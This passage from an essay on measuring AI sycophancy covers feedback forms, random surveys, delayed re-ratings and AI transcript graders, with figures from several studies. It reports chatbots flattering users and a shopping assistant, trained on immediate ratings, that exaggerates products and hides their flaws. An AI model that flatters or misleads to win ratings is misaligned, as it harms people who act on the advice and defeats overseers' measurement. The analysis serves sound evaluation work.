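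The layout of a form can also prevent users from reporting flattery. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a form for rating AI summaries of search results on a five-point scale. People who choose 4 or 5 then see a list of reasons for being satisfied, and people who choose 1 to 3 see reasons for being dissatisfied. A founder who gave the praise a 5 would therefore have no box to tick for a missing warning.

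*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used a form without this problem. Its expert raters all judged the same six statements about each reply, including one about over-pleasing, and then named one thing they would add or change. They also ranked the replies twice, once for overall quality and once for long-term impact. A company could ask ordinary users to name a change and rank replies in the same way, since neither task mentions flattery and both direct attention to what an answer lacks.

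### High ratings for failed tasks

*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overall rating can miss. The researchers gave 26 college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. Its form asked students to describe the conversation and its purpose, say how it had gone, share a link to it, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers could read the full transcript for 194 of the reports.

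Satisfaction averaged 4.19, but by the students' own accounts, 45 of the conversations (about 23%) had failed. Only about 12 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so at least 33 of the failures must have received a 3 or higher. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4. The fault didn't show in that rating, but when asked how the conversation went, the student wrote that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time".

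None of the researchers' six failure categories concerned flattery. The categories covered misunderstood requests, long exchanges that never reached a usable result, factual errors, refusals, missing sources, and dissatisfaction without a clear cause. ChatGPT may still have flattered the students, because the researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one. They would have recorded a flattering answer that pleased a student as a success.

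Conversations about planning and advice, where a chatbot has plenty of room to flatter, had the lowest failure rate of any common type of request, at 3 of 26. The advice may have been good, or the students may not yet have discovered what was wrong with it. Ojewale and colleagues similarly say that conversations with factual errors had an average rating of 3.57, higher than for most other failures, probably because some students had only partly noticed the mistakes.

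The students also chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the 23% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails students in general. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an option to collect a random share of conversations automatically and comparing the failure rates. Groups that use the extension can also change the form, so they could add a question about whether ChatGPT had pointed out any problems.

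### People who would answer but never press

Some users notice flattery but never report it because nobody asks. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about chatbot conversations that had gone badly for *Feedback by Design* (2026). By the paper's attributions, eight complained that chatbots agreed with them when they were wrong or told them what they wanted to hear. That is a much higher share than in Awan and colleagues' survey, but the sample was small, and the interviews let people mention more than one complaint and answer follow-up questions.

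Four of those eight had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. One, who hadn't known that giving feedback was possible, said that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear, and that makes me uncomfortable". Another said that ChatGPT had never asked for feedback. A count of downvotes would have missed all four, but they might have answered a direct question.

The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback. Chatbots lose track of the user's goal, so people give up instead of correcting them. Checking an answer takes effort, so people skip it. People also struggle to explain what is wrong, and their feedback, such as "try again", often has too little detail for the chatbot to act on.

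The researchers built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with added tools, to test whether a better interface would help. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two answers side by side, or open a panel with model-generated questions that prompted them to clarify vague complaints. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

| Users' feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
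|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

These results suggest tying a question to a particular passage and to the user's goal. Asking the founder "Which part of your costs did this answer check?" should get a more useful reply than asking "How was this answer?" But detailed questions take effort to answer. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and they were no more satisfied with the finished text.

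The tools mainly help people describe a problem they have already seen. Participants were writing about their own experiences, so they knew things that the model didn't. The tools also did little about unchecked answers. One interviewee described checking an answer as "more of a gut check", which is unlikely to catch flattery that feels right.

### What a random sample would find

Suppose the company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users about the latest answer they received, and all of them reply. As in the earlier example, 5% of the answers are flattering. Users report a problem with 30% of the flattering answers and mistakenly report one with 5% of the others.

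The company then gets reports about 15 of the 50 flattering answers and about 47.5 of the other 950. Of these about 63 reports, 24% concern flattering answers, compared with 3.4% of downvotes. If flattery doubles, reports rise from 6.25% of replies to 7.5%, whereas the downvote rate falls. By the same standards as before, an A/B test needs about 6,400 replies per version to detect the change, instead of 313,000 ratings.

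The survey would miss most of the flattering answers. If the chatbot gave 100,000 answers in that period and 5,000 were flattering, the survey would have identified 15 of those 5,000. The survey is still useful because it shows whether flattery is becoming more or less common.

Even that depends on the 30% figure, which could be an average of very different groups. Perhaps 10 of the 50 flattered users were irritated and 9 of them reported the flattery, while the other 40 were content and only 6 reported it. The survey would then detect 90% of the flattery that irritated users and miss 85% of the flattery that users enjoyed.

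Small changes in a question's wording can also be mistaken for changes in the model. If a more leading question raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.3%, reports would increase by about as much as if flattery had doubled. The company therefore has to keep the wording fixed, and it could offer balanced choices, such as "too critical", "about right" and "too agreeable".

Most people will probably ignore the question. If one in ten replies, the company has to ask 64,000 users of each version to get 6,400 replies. If people with something to report are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they will make up 11.8% of replies instead of 6.25%. This bias matters less when comparing two versions, provided people are as likely to reply about one version as the other.

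### Asking later

Some users can't answer accurately on the day because they don't yet know how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people rate a chatbot again after learning the outcome. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using another AI model to play the customers. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had learned something about the result of the purchase.

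The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the assistant about them. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant out of 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

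| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other. The worse one tended to exaggerate the products' good points and hide the bad ones, and people noticed only when they saw what they had bought. This is misleading salesmanship rather than flattery of the user, but praise for a losing business plan also gets a good rating because the user rates it before seeing how the plan turns out.

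Real outcomes are usually slower and less clear. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait in training by simulating the outcome, and a company could try something similar with users. It could show the founder that 50 boxes a day would lose $100 a day, then ask for a new rating of the answer. But someone would first have to find the loss in the conversation.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried delayed questions in everyday use. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about things like shopping, travel and homework. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension showed them that conversation and asked them to rate it again. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the first and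 second rating.

Trust ratings changed in 40 of the pairs and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

This evidence is preliminary. There were only eight participants, most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. The researchers also had no comparison group that gave second ratings without such a prompt, so some of the fall may come from asking twice.

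Answering questions about a chatbot can change how people see it. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice that the chatbot was too affirming, and decided not to take its feedback too seriously. That is probably good for the participant, but people who answer many surveys stop being typical users, so a company should question new people each time. It would also need their permission to link a later answer to an old conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues stored browsing records on the participant's own computer and asked for consent each time they wanted to see any.

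### Reading conversations instead of asking users

A company can check for flattery without relying on users by having a transcript grader, which is an AI model, read a random sample of conversations and label the flattering answers. The sample includes conversations that nobody rated and answers that users loved.

The Meta grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study votes judges the user's claims before it judges the answer, so it doesn't flag agreement with a valid claim. If a message contains several claims, the most serious lapse determines the label.

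To test the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers themselves. The grader matched the majority label on 275 (92%). On 99 further examples, it matched the agreed judgment of five experts 93% of the time. These are good results for a task on which careful people often disagree. However, the three researchers discussed conflicting cases before settling their labels, which probably made the standard clearer than it would be in practice.

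A grader with 92% accuracy can still give misleading results when flattery is rare. Suppose it is right about 92% of flattering answers and 92% of others. In a sample of 1,000 answers with 50 flattering ones, it correctly flags 46 and wrongly flags 76. Only 38% of its flags are correct, and flattery appears to affect 12.2% of answers instead of 5%. If the company then cut flattery to 1%, the grader would still flag 8.8% of answers, so an 80% reduction would look like a reduction of about a quarter.

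The company can correct for this if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Let $Q$ be the share of answers that the grader flags, $s$ the share of flattering answers it catches, and $a$ its false-alarm rate. The true share of flattering answers is then

$$f = \frac{Q - a}{s - a}$$

With the figures above, the formula gives $(0.122 - 0.08)/(0.92 - 0.08)$, or 5%. The result is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, $a$. If the real rate is 10% and the company believes it is 8%, the formula gives 7.3%. People therefore need to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers, and repeat this when the chatbot changes. A friendlier version could raise the false-alarm rate, since Isley and colleagues found that standard tests misclassify courtesy as flattery.

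AI graders may also judge by a general impression. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, human readers rated the flattering chatbot about 0.4 points out of 5 more excited than the challenging one. Three AI models that scored a larger set of the same kind of conversations put the difference at 1.9 to 2.2 points. Detecting sycophancy in one chatbot seems to have raised the models' scores for it on everything, including excitement, where people saw little difference.

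Once a company has reliable labels, it can compare them with the ratings. The measured rates would replace the most uncertain assumption in the downvote example, that users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the flattering answers they rate and 15% of the others. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 680 rated flattering answers, which the company could expect to find among 13,600 rated answers. People would need to confirm the grader's flags, because a grader with 92% accuracy would wrongly flag so many other answers that the five-point gap would appear to be about two points.

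A grader also has access only to the conversation. In the lunch example, the founder typed in the costs, so a grader can work out the $2 loss. If the founder had described only the menu, the grader might reasonably find nothing wrong with an encouraging answer. A grader can check from the transcript whether the answer mentioned a problem, so targeted questions are best used to ask users for what the transcript leaves out, such as what they already knew, what they did next and how it went.

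### What companies have measured

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured related behaviour in real use. OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5 showed a 69% fall in sycophantic answers among free users, but not how common such answers were to begin with. If the false-alarm rate was the same for both models, at most 31% of the older model's answers flagged as sycophantic among free users can have been false alarms, because a larger share would have kept the total from falling by 69%.

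Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations in a study of disempowerment. They flagged severe potential for reality distortion in fewer than one in a thousand. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so the false-alarm rate for that label must also have been below about one in a thousand. A grader can therefore raise very few false alarms when screening for extreme cases, but this doesn't show how accurately it would count ordinary flattery, which is more common and harder to define.

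Many of the tests that companies publish are good for comparing models on hard cases, but only a random sample of conversations can show how often users meet a problem. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes safety tests based on difficult conversations from real use, many of which earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use. Cost is unlikely to rule out a random sample for flattery, since OpenAI already runs automatic monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have GPT-6 Astra use tools.

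A single measurement can also go out of date quickly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers used an AI grader to count good and bad behaviours in conversations with several versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In August, the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through its developer interface and counted about ten times as many bad behaviours as good ones. The same test in October gave roughly the opposite result.
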